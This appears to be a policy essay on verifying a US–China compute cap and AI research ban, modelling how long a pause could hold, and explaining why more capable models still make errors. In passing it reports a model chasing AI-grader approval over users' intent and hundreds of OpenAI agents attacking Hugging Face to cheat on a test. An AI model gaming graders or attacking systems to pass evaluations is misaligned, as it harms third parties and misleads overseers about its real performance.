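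A 16-chip limit will become less effective if training methods keep improving. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. A model that 16 chips could train in five years today would take them about 20 months after one year, 7 months after two years and 22 days after four. To keep the training time at five years, governments would have to cut the limit to about five chips after one year and two after two years. After three years, even one H100 could train the model in less than five years.

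Scher and colleagues foresee that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Most chips at the monitored sites would be running existing models, which the treaty allows. Inspectors would have to make sure none were training a forbidden model.

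One approach is to audit how a data centre uses its chips. The data centre records what each chip did, and inspectors check part of the record by repeating some of the work on computers that both sides trust. The owner then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for an illegal training run. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so its owner would have to account for more than 90% of them. With 100,000 chips, the owner would have to account for 99%. The largest data centres thus need the most exact records, although they are the easiest to find. Repeating the work also requires a computing centre that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider "a tall order".

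They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. During training, chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model's parameters. A chip that answers users' questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models but would be inefficient at large-scale training. This would require only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

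A third possibility is a tamper-proof processor attached to each chip, which could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it connects to. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. They were less hopeful about judging a chip's activity from its power consumption, because a determined government could probably disguise it. Reinforcement learning complicates all of these methods, because it involves a model generating attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

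Scher and Thiergart concluded that most verification methods needed years of research and development, but that physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. Relying on physical access makes an early agreement possible but more intrusive. American and Chinese inspectors would spend long periods inside each other's most valuable data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sensitive information could leak.

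### Checking the limits on research

Research needs far less hardware than training a frontier model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP, to develop. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in less than four days, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

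Two things would make a ban somewhat easier to enforce. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to test them. And probably at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut such work to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

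Scher examines 28 ways to check that researchers obey the rules. The table compares eight of them.

| Method | Existing model for it | Readiness | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | US financial regulator's programme, which has paid over $2 billion since 2010 | Ready | Depends on someone coming forward |
| Interviews with researchers | Chemical Weapons Convention | Ready | People can lie |
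| Signed statements from several employees | Executives' certification of US company accounts | Ready | Ineffective against a skilled violator |
| Full-time auditors inside companies | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants since 1978 | Has a long precedent | Outsiders see sensitive work |
| AI that reviews research code | Software that looks for bugs | Needs development | Someone may deceive the reviewing AI |
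| Review of all training code at monitored sites for new methods | Automated code review | Needs secure procedures | Covers only known sites |
| Monitored work devices and secure offices | Classified government work | Software exists; outside oversight is new | Very intrusive |
| Chips that run only approved models | Copy protection for films and music | Not ready | Copy protection has often failed |

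For secret projects, Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work. For known companies, automated checks could protect privacy by limiting human review to suspicious findings. Reviewing training code would be especially useful because it would limit the value of secret research. Someone might discover a better method using a few hidden chips, but could not use it on a large monitored cluster without inspectors noticing.

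AI may undermine the enforcement methods that work best today. A secret project currently needs experts, who can give interviews, defect or report their employer. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only computing power. Governments may find it easier to justify intensive monitoring of AI systems than of people, but they would still have to find the computers running them. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

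### Enforcement inside the United States

A purely domestic ban would be easier to police. The government knows which companies train the largest models, and most of them would probably obey. The Department of Energy, which would run the testing programme in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, already protects nuclear secrets and could supply the auditors. Congress would have to give the auditors authority to register large clusters, enter data centres, read the records of what the chips did and obtain sales records from chip suppliers.

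The Constitution limits such inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner objects. It has since allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries. Congress could strengthen its legal position by requiring a licence for large AI clusters and making inspections a condition of the licence.

Inspections by foreigners are more sensitive. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets member countries demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, with no right of refusal. No country has ever used this power. However, the American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress added the same exception to an AI treaty, China would have good reason to doubt American compliance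 at the sites it most wanted to see.

No court has ruled on whether a compute cap would violate the right to free speech. Federal appeals courts held in 2000 and 2001 that computer code can be speech, but that the government may regulate what the code does. Legal scholars disagree about how much protection AI should receive. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment probably protects the output of AI models, mainly because users have a right to listen and to use such tools to speak. Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general right to distribute a model's parameters, which people cannot read and which mostly serve to make a machine work.

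A compute cap has a fairly strong legal defence because it applies to every large model, whatever the model might write. Courts are usually more tolerant of laws that do not single out a subject or opinion. The treaty's restrictions on research are much more vulnerable to legal challenge because they would forbid teaching and publishing on particular topics. Scher cites as precedents an American law that automatically classifies information about nuclear weapons design and another that lets the government keep some patent applications secret. But the courts have never fully settled the limits of such secrecy. In 1979, a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. More efficient ways to train AI have far more peaceful uses than bomb designs, so a ban on publishing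 them would be harder to defend.

Owners could also object that the government was taking their property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that this protection covers movable goods as well as land, so the government would probably have to pay for any chips it confiscated. A cap on training alone is legally safer because owners would keep their chips and could still earn money by running existing models. The 16-chip rule falls between the two because it would force many owners to move or sell equipment. Owners might bring a separate claim over permanent inspectors. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that a rule giving union organisers access to farms was a taking, but it made an exception for reasonable inspections required by a licence.

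Even a constitutional system could be abused, because a government that tracks researchers and controls access to computing power could use those powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because a race could leave superintelligence in the hands of very few people. That argument is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon.

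### If the United States stopped alone

Scher and colleagues estimate from 2025 data that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years.

If the leader stops, a follower may need longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, distinguishes progress a follower makes through its own research from progress it makes by learning from the leader. A leader that has stopped produces nothing new to learn from, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. Gan takes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. From these figures, Gan calculates that the follower would initially owe 81% of its progress to the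 leader, but does not measure this share.

American security agencies believe that Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models. In September 2026, they accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports this dispute but adds that, by some measures, Chinese models are as capable as American ones. If so, the United States would have little or no lead to use up during a pause. Even a one-year lead would be much shorter than the halt Scher and colleagues want.

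### How Washington and Beijing responded to pacing

Amodei's September 2026 essay was an early test of the two governments' willingness to slow down. The next day, President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation but gave no details, and that he blamed "negative forces" for warnings about things that "won't happen".

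China objected to a different part of the essay. Amodei wanted Chinese cooperation on a global slowdown, but also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also called for action against chip smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. A Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety could look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

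Lee's question points to a conflict between export controls and monitoring. Export controls keep chips in fewer countries, and Scher and Thiergart point out that this makes monitoring easier because fewer governments have to take part. But the controls also give China a reason to see monitoring as another way for the United States to stay ahead. An agreement would probably have to offer China something in return, such as access to chips at monitored sites for permitted uses.

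Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Amodei himself concedes a verifiable limit between the two countries may be out of reach. That same weekend, President Xi was promoting a Chinese-led network for open-source AI to developing countries. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, thought important groups might not take up the idea of pacing until one of the two governments showed it was at least possible.

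China and the United States have since taken small steps. After a summit in Washington in late September, both governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports no major breakthrough. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An incident channel could help in an emergency like the Hugging Face attack, but it gives neither side the right to count the other's chips.

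### How long an agreement could hold

Gan models how long the two governments, if they agreed to pause, would both have a reason to comply. In the model, a leader and a follower stop improving their AI for a planned 36 months but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume, and the other would restart its own programme if it found out in time.

The visible gap between the leader and the follower stays the same during the pause, but Gan assumes that the world's computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later therefore has more compute and catches up sooner. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. The leader has that long to detect the cheating and respond.

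In Gan's example, each country values mutual restraint at C = 2.5, a successful secret advance at T = 3.2 and an open race at R = 1.0. Monitoring finds a cheater at an average rate of m times a month, and w is the number of months available to respond. The chance of detection within that time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater who is caught ends up in a race, worth 1.0, and one who escapes gets 3.2. Cheating does not pay if

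m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w = 0.383 / w

Each country must also find the monitoring worth its cost. Gan sets this cost at 27m, and mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept m above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w, the follower's catch-up time, is at least 6.9 months. It falls below that after 18.9 months, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either side.

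The date depends heavily on the assumptions, several of which Gan varies:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| A country needs two months to restart after finding a violation | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
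| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader's own opportunity to cheat also grows with compute | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never supportable |

Gan acknowledges that the values the governments place on survival and control are not based on evidence, and does not present 18.9 months as a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that a country gains a decisive advantage simply by overtaking its paused rival. "Supportable" is also a modest standard, because at the minimum level of monitoring a cheater would still have a 68% chance of not being caught in time. Cheating is not worthwhile in the example because the open race that follows detection is so much worse than cooperation.

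A more dangerous race can make cooperation harder to sustain. Gan's main example uses fairly mild risks, but the scenario behind it gives a race an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to respond cannot deter it. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous and the threat more believable, but even then cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

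Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in Lawfare in March 2025 that a close race makes a truce more sensible, because cooperation can preserve the balance of power. Gan finds that an agreement between near equals needs more monitoring and ends sooner. Both can be right, because equal rivals may gain the most from a truce but also have the least time to react if one of them breaks it.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal that prompted Gan's paper, includes a five-year pause, more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example. Better control of chips could narrow that difference. The cheater in Gan's example secretly resumes its entire normal research programme, with all the compute accumulated during the pause. If inspectors had already brought the large clusters into monitored sites, a cheater would have only its hidden chips and would catch up more slowly. If the two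 countries also stopped adding computing power, the response time in the example would stay at 12 months instead of shrinking.

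## Why more capable systems still make errors

Even a perfectly enforced compute cap would leave existing models in use, and those models make mistakes, as larger ones would. The case for regulating use instead of size starts from the claim that greater capability never removes errors, so a society has to cope with them whichever models it allows. The weak form of this claim is that error rates never reach zero, and the strong form is that errors stay frequent however capable the systems become.

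### Capability, reliability and aim

Capability is what a system can do at its best. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) lists a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, among AI's recent achievements.

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at tasks it is able to do. Kelly and colleagues gave models a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of the mugs in front had no steam rising from them. The correct answer is four, but models from several companies got it wrong, even though nearly every model tested could solve at least one question in almost any group of closely related questions.

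A system may aim for a result that its developers or users did not intend. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but tends to pursue whatever an AI grader would rate highly, even if the user wanted something else.

In this section, an error means that a system working towards the intended result gets something wrong that it could have got right. This includes a confident wrong answer about a fact the system doesn't know, because it could have said that it didn't know. A misaligned system is pursuing the wrong result, and making fewer errors would only help it do so more effectively. The argument for a ban rests mainly on misalignment, so evidence about errors doesn't affect most of it.

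### Missing information and unfamiliar questions

Some errors occur because the system never received the information it needed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and a model that answers about mobile phones. A more capable system would still lack that information, although a careful one could ask for it.

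Some questions have no pattern to learn. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling mostly follows rules, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. For other questions, such as what a well-encrypted message contains, no feasible computation could find the answer.

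Models also make errors when a question differs from those in their training data. A model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may answer a more familiar question instead. Kelly and colleagues found this kind of error in about 8% of the wrong answers they collected. In these cases, the model gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle, although the question had changed the one condition the solution depended on.

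Other errors are easier to remove. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it processes tokens instead of single letters. Kalai and colleagues attribute this error to a poor model. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the better model here, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### What the theorem proves

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, prove that pretraining produces some errors even if the training text contains none. They consider a base model, which has finished pretraining but has had no later training. Each plausible response to a prompt is either valid or an error. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model responds with an error.

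The proof links this rate to an easier task, which is to judge whether a given response is valid. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid responses from the training text and half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities supply the verdicts. A response counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of quiz items this procedure gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

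err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses. If |V| or |E| varies between prompts, the theorem uses the largest |V| and the smallest |E|. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between how often training responses are above the threshold and how often the model's own responses are.

Suppose that, for a single prompt, the procedure wrongly accepts a share q of the possible errors and wrongly rejects a share m of the valid training responses. Since half the quiz items are valid and half are errors, err_iiv = (m + q)/2. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces one of them with a probability of at least q. The model's own responses fall at or below the threshold with probability m, give or take δ. Valid responses account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest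 are errors. The model's total error rate is therefore at least m + q − |V|/|E| − δ, which equals 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. If the model is perfectly calibrated and misjudges 10% of the quiz items, at least about 19.5% of its answers are errors.

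For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues can also estimate the error rate from the training data. They use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of observations that have occurred exactly once indicates how likely the next one is to be entirely new. Call the share of training examples whose fact appears only once sr, and the number of examples N. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

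If 20% of 100 million birthday examples concern a birthday that appears only once, a calibrated base model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. This bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be hardly higher than 20% in this case.

The second result assumes that the right answers are random and independent of one another, and that each fact can be stated in only one way. Both results assume error-free training text, but real text contains many mistakes, which should make the true error rate higher. The assumption with the most effect is that δ is small, which pretraining tends to ensure. A model that systematically gave too much or too little probability to the responses above the threshold could lower its loss by rescaling those probabilities, so a well-trained model has little left to gain from doing so.

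Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version in 2024. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that the 2024 version had no prompts and no real notion of truth. In that version, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true. The 2025 version adds prompts and counts "I don't know" as a valid response.

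### Systems that may decline to answer

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", so their theorem does not show that every AI system must make errors. They describe a system that never errs because it answers only from a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem allows this because the system is badly calibrated in the technical sense, meaning that its responses don't follow the probabilities of the training text, so δ is large. Training after pretraining can also make a model less calibrated in this sense. The theorem therefore gives no minimum error rate for a finished product that may decline to answer.

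A system that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is useless. Turing described the choice between declining to answer and risking errors in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947. Logicians had shown that no machine can decide every mathematical question, so a machine that is never wrong must sometimes give no answer. Turing suggested letting it give occasional wrong answers instead, as mathematicians do when they try out new methods. Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes* records his conclusion that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible. His remark applies to machines that attempt every question, and it gives no reason to expect frequent errors.

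Released models still guess, partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 60% sure should decline, because answering would lose it three points on average (0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3).

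Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test that penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, the "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This is really a guessing rate, because it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted ignorance.

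These rates differ widely between leading models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at the highest effort setting. It then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium effort) and Gemini 4 Argon each had a rate of 4%.

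A model can have a high guessing rate and still give few wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. In an earlier edition of the test, the lowest guessing rate was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that Artificial Analysis lists as having no reasoning. Large size is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to hold back when it doesn't know the answer.

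### How errors add up over a long task

A single wrong answer may do little harm, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps, each depending on the ones before. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability p^n.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
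| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. If it made a tenth as many errors per step, it would complete that task about 90% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time.

Checking a system's work can make it more likely to complete a long task. A system that makes errors on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the errors at each step, never raises a false alarm, and makes the system repeat any step it rejects. The error rate then falls to about 0.1%, and the chance of success rises to 90%. If the system instead makes three independent attempts at every step and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to 0.03% and the chance of success rises to 97%. A perfect check of the final result also helps, because the system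 can retry the whole task if it fails. With a 37% chance per attempt, it has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

But restarting works only if failed attempts do no lasting damage. An agent can discard a draft report and write another, but it can't take back an email or a payment. The arithmetic also holds only if mistakes are independent, and the best current evidence on simple tasks suggests that they often aren't.

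### Easy questions that models keep getting wrong

Kelly and colleagues at Google built Humanity's First Exam from questions that most people find easy. They began with 315 questions, each with several variants that changed a detail, such as a name or the layout of a picture. Four people tried each original question without tools, and the researchers kept it only if at least three got it right. After a further check for ambiguity, 136 groups of four questions remained, 544 in all. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times.

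The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure requires a model to answer each of the four questions in a group correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

| Model | Right on a single try | At least one success in four tries | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
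| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 25.6% |

If errors were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would give 16 right answers in a row about 70% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 23%. Both did much better because their errors cluster on certain questions. This helps a user whose questions fall elsewhere, but it makes a second attempt less useful. GPT-6.2 Astra did hardly better with four tries at a question than with one, because it failed the same few questions nearly every time. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, was less consistent and gained over ten percentage points from the extra tries.

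Asking another company's model to check the answer may not help. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they nearly always solved the other three. Visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging positions, made up 73% of wrong answers. Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its score on the strict measure from 55% to 97.5% in mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% in visual ones.

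These figures are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of several slightly older models had got wrong. They also don't show that people are more reliable. On the original questions that survived the selection, individual people were right 91% of the time, less often than the best models, and nobody tested whether a person could answer 16 in a row correctly. The test does show that a model can be excellent at mathematics and still repeatedly fail to count mugs correctly, for no reason its users could guess.

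### Erratic and systematic failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether failures become more or less systematic as models improve. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times. Its error is all bias if it picks the same wrong option every time, but much of the error is variance if its answers scatter over several options. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and safety tests.

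The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Even among attempts at the same question, those that ran longer than usual were more erratic, although about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy general knowledge questions but more erratic on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

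Kelly and colleagues' results match the finding for easy questions, since the strongest model they tested made the most consistent errors. Together, the two studies suggest that repeating a task helps a strong model most when the task is hard. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to difficult science questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change.

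Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through something like industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. Their models date from 2025, and the largest Qwen3 model they used has only 32 billion parameters. Error-incoherence is a share of the total error, so it can rise while errors of both kinds become rarer. Most importantly, their main tasks had clear right answers, and they believe none of these tasks rewarded the wrong thing. They say that errors from a badly specified goal could come to dominate as other errors shrink. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test were pursuing a badly specified goal with some consistency.

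A consistent error doesn't prove that a model has the wrong aim. A model that miscounts the same mugs six times out of six has a large bias but no hidden purpose. To tell error from misalignment, an investigator has to find out what the system was trying to do, and repetition alone won't show that.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean remove one kind of error entirely. A person or an AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Without such a check, a proof of 10,000 steps, each 99.9% reliable, would be free of mistakes about once in 22,000 attempts. The AI can make any number of these mistakes while it searches for a proof, because the kernel won't accept a proof that contains one, however long the proof is. Kelly and colleagues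 mention AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, as another result checked in this way.

An AI that publishes only accepted proofs, and otherwise reports that it has none, is a practical example of the system that Kalai and colleagues describe. It is also extremely capable, so their exception isn't limited to trivial question-and-answer lists.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. A mathematician may leave out a condition when translating a theorem into Lean, and the computer will then correctly prove the wrong theorem. Engineers can likewise prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input, but the specification may omit a danger nobody thought of. Most work has no formal specification at all. No one can write down, in a language a kernel accepts, what makes a diagnosis right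 or a letter to a customer appropriate.

### Never zero, but not always frequent

More capable general-purpose systems will still make some errors when they have to answer open questions about the world, because users will leave things out, some facts follow no pattern, and some situations will be new. A narrow system that declines to answer or submits its work to a proof checker can avoid whole classes of error, so this doesn't apply to every system.

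More capable systems make fewer errors when the task stays the same. The single-try failure rate on Humanity's First Exam fell from 14.3% to 6.6% between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The best accuracy on Artificial Analysis' factual questions rose from 57%, when the firm ranked GPT-5.5 first, to 67% and then to 79% by late 2026. The 79% came from a harder test, because the firm had removed questions that models no longer got wrong.

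Errors can seem permanent because testers replace easy questions with harder ones, which lowers most models' scores even though the models haven't changed. Users similarly give better systems more difficult work. In a test that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September, models answered questions about long professional documents, and a task counted only if the answer met all its criteria. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 33%.

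Longer tasks can offset a lower error rate. With an error rate of ε per step, a system has an even chance of completing about 0.69/ε steps without an error, which is 69 steps at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. If errors become ten times rarer and people make these tasks ten times longer, half of them will still fail. Kelly and colleagues cite research on AI agents in which consistency improved more slowly than average accuracy. So failures may well stay common on the longest and hardest jobs, even as they become rare on jobs that systems have done for years. Failure rates need to be measured for each model and job, since two leading models released within weeks of each other can have guessing rates of 4% and 59%.

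## When errors can be tolerated

A hospital that knows how often a model fails still has to decide whether to use it, and a legislature has to decide whether anyone may build a more capable one. Among people who agree that AI will keep making some errors, some think nobody should build the most capable systems, while others see no point in limiting a model's size.

### Two arguments from the same fact

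The argument against building starts from the harm that one error could do:

1. Every AI system that acts in the open world will make some errors.
2. The more capable the system, the more harm a single error can do.
3. Beyond some level of capability, one error could do harm that nobody can repair.
4. Nobody should build a system that will make errors if one of them could do such harm.

It follows that nobody should build systems beyond that level. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argue similarly in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*. Cybersecurity experts try to reduce the number of successful attacks, but the safeguards on a superintelligent system would have to work every time, because one failure might leave no chance of recovery. They think no security system can be that reliable.

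The opposing argument starts from how ordinary errors are:

1. AI systems of every size make errors, and so do people.
2. A cap on size would therefore not get rid of errors.
3. Society keeps human error tolerable with training, checks, insurance and courts.
4. Similar methods will work for AI.

Society should therefore manage AI's errors instead of capping the size of models. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of lawyers who defend people too poor to hire their own, treats AI errors as no more avoidable than human ones and asks which errors people can tolerate, in what circumstances, and how to control them.

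Supporters of a ban can accept that small models make errors too, because a cap is meant to limit the worst error, not the number of errors. Opponents can accept that powerful systems do more harm when they fail, as airliners do compared with bicycles. The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI could make a mistake that nobody can repair. If it could, courts and insurance would come too late. Otherwise, a ban would give up the benefits of better AI to prevent losses that society could have absorbed.

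The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne extend the first argument in *AI Safety*. They conclude that if an AI system is certain to fail eventually, and its failures get worse as it gains power, a safety measure that postpones the first failure does harm. They compare this to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, so giving it to her would only make the fall worse.

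Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise. An optimist can deny that failure is certain. Others can deny that later failures must be worse, because people can build safeguards that limit the damage. Still others can accept a worse first failure in order to learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues doubt all these answers. They reply to the optimist that keeping AI safe is like hitting an ever smaller target with a dart, while causing harm takes no precision.

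Their premise that failure is certain is still the weak point. They define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. Models will no doubt keep making small errors, such as miscounting mugs and guessing birthdays, but that doesn't make it certain that one of them will kill 10,000 people. An argument for a ban doesn't need this certainty, however, because even a small chance of a large enough loss may be too much.

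### Expected harm

A simple formula combines the chance and the loss:

expected harm = number of decisions × chance of error × loss per error

Suppose a system makes a million decisions, gets 1% of them wrong, and loses $100 on each error. The expected harm is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × $100 = $1 million. Another system makes a single decision, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 trillion. Its expected harm is $10 million, ten times as much, although it will almost certainly not make an error.

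Harm can also rise while the error rate falls. Suppose a new version of the first system makes errors a tenth as often. Its users trust it more, so they give it 20 times as many decisions, with five times as much money at stake in each. The expected harm is now 20,000,000 × 0.001 × $500 = $10 million, ten times what it was. The new version may still be worth using, because if each decision saves $2, it saves $40 million in total.

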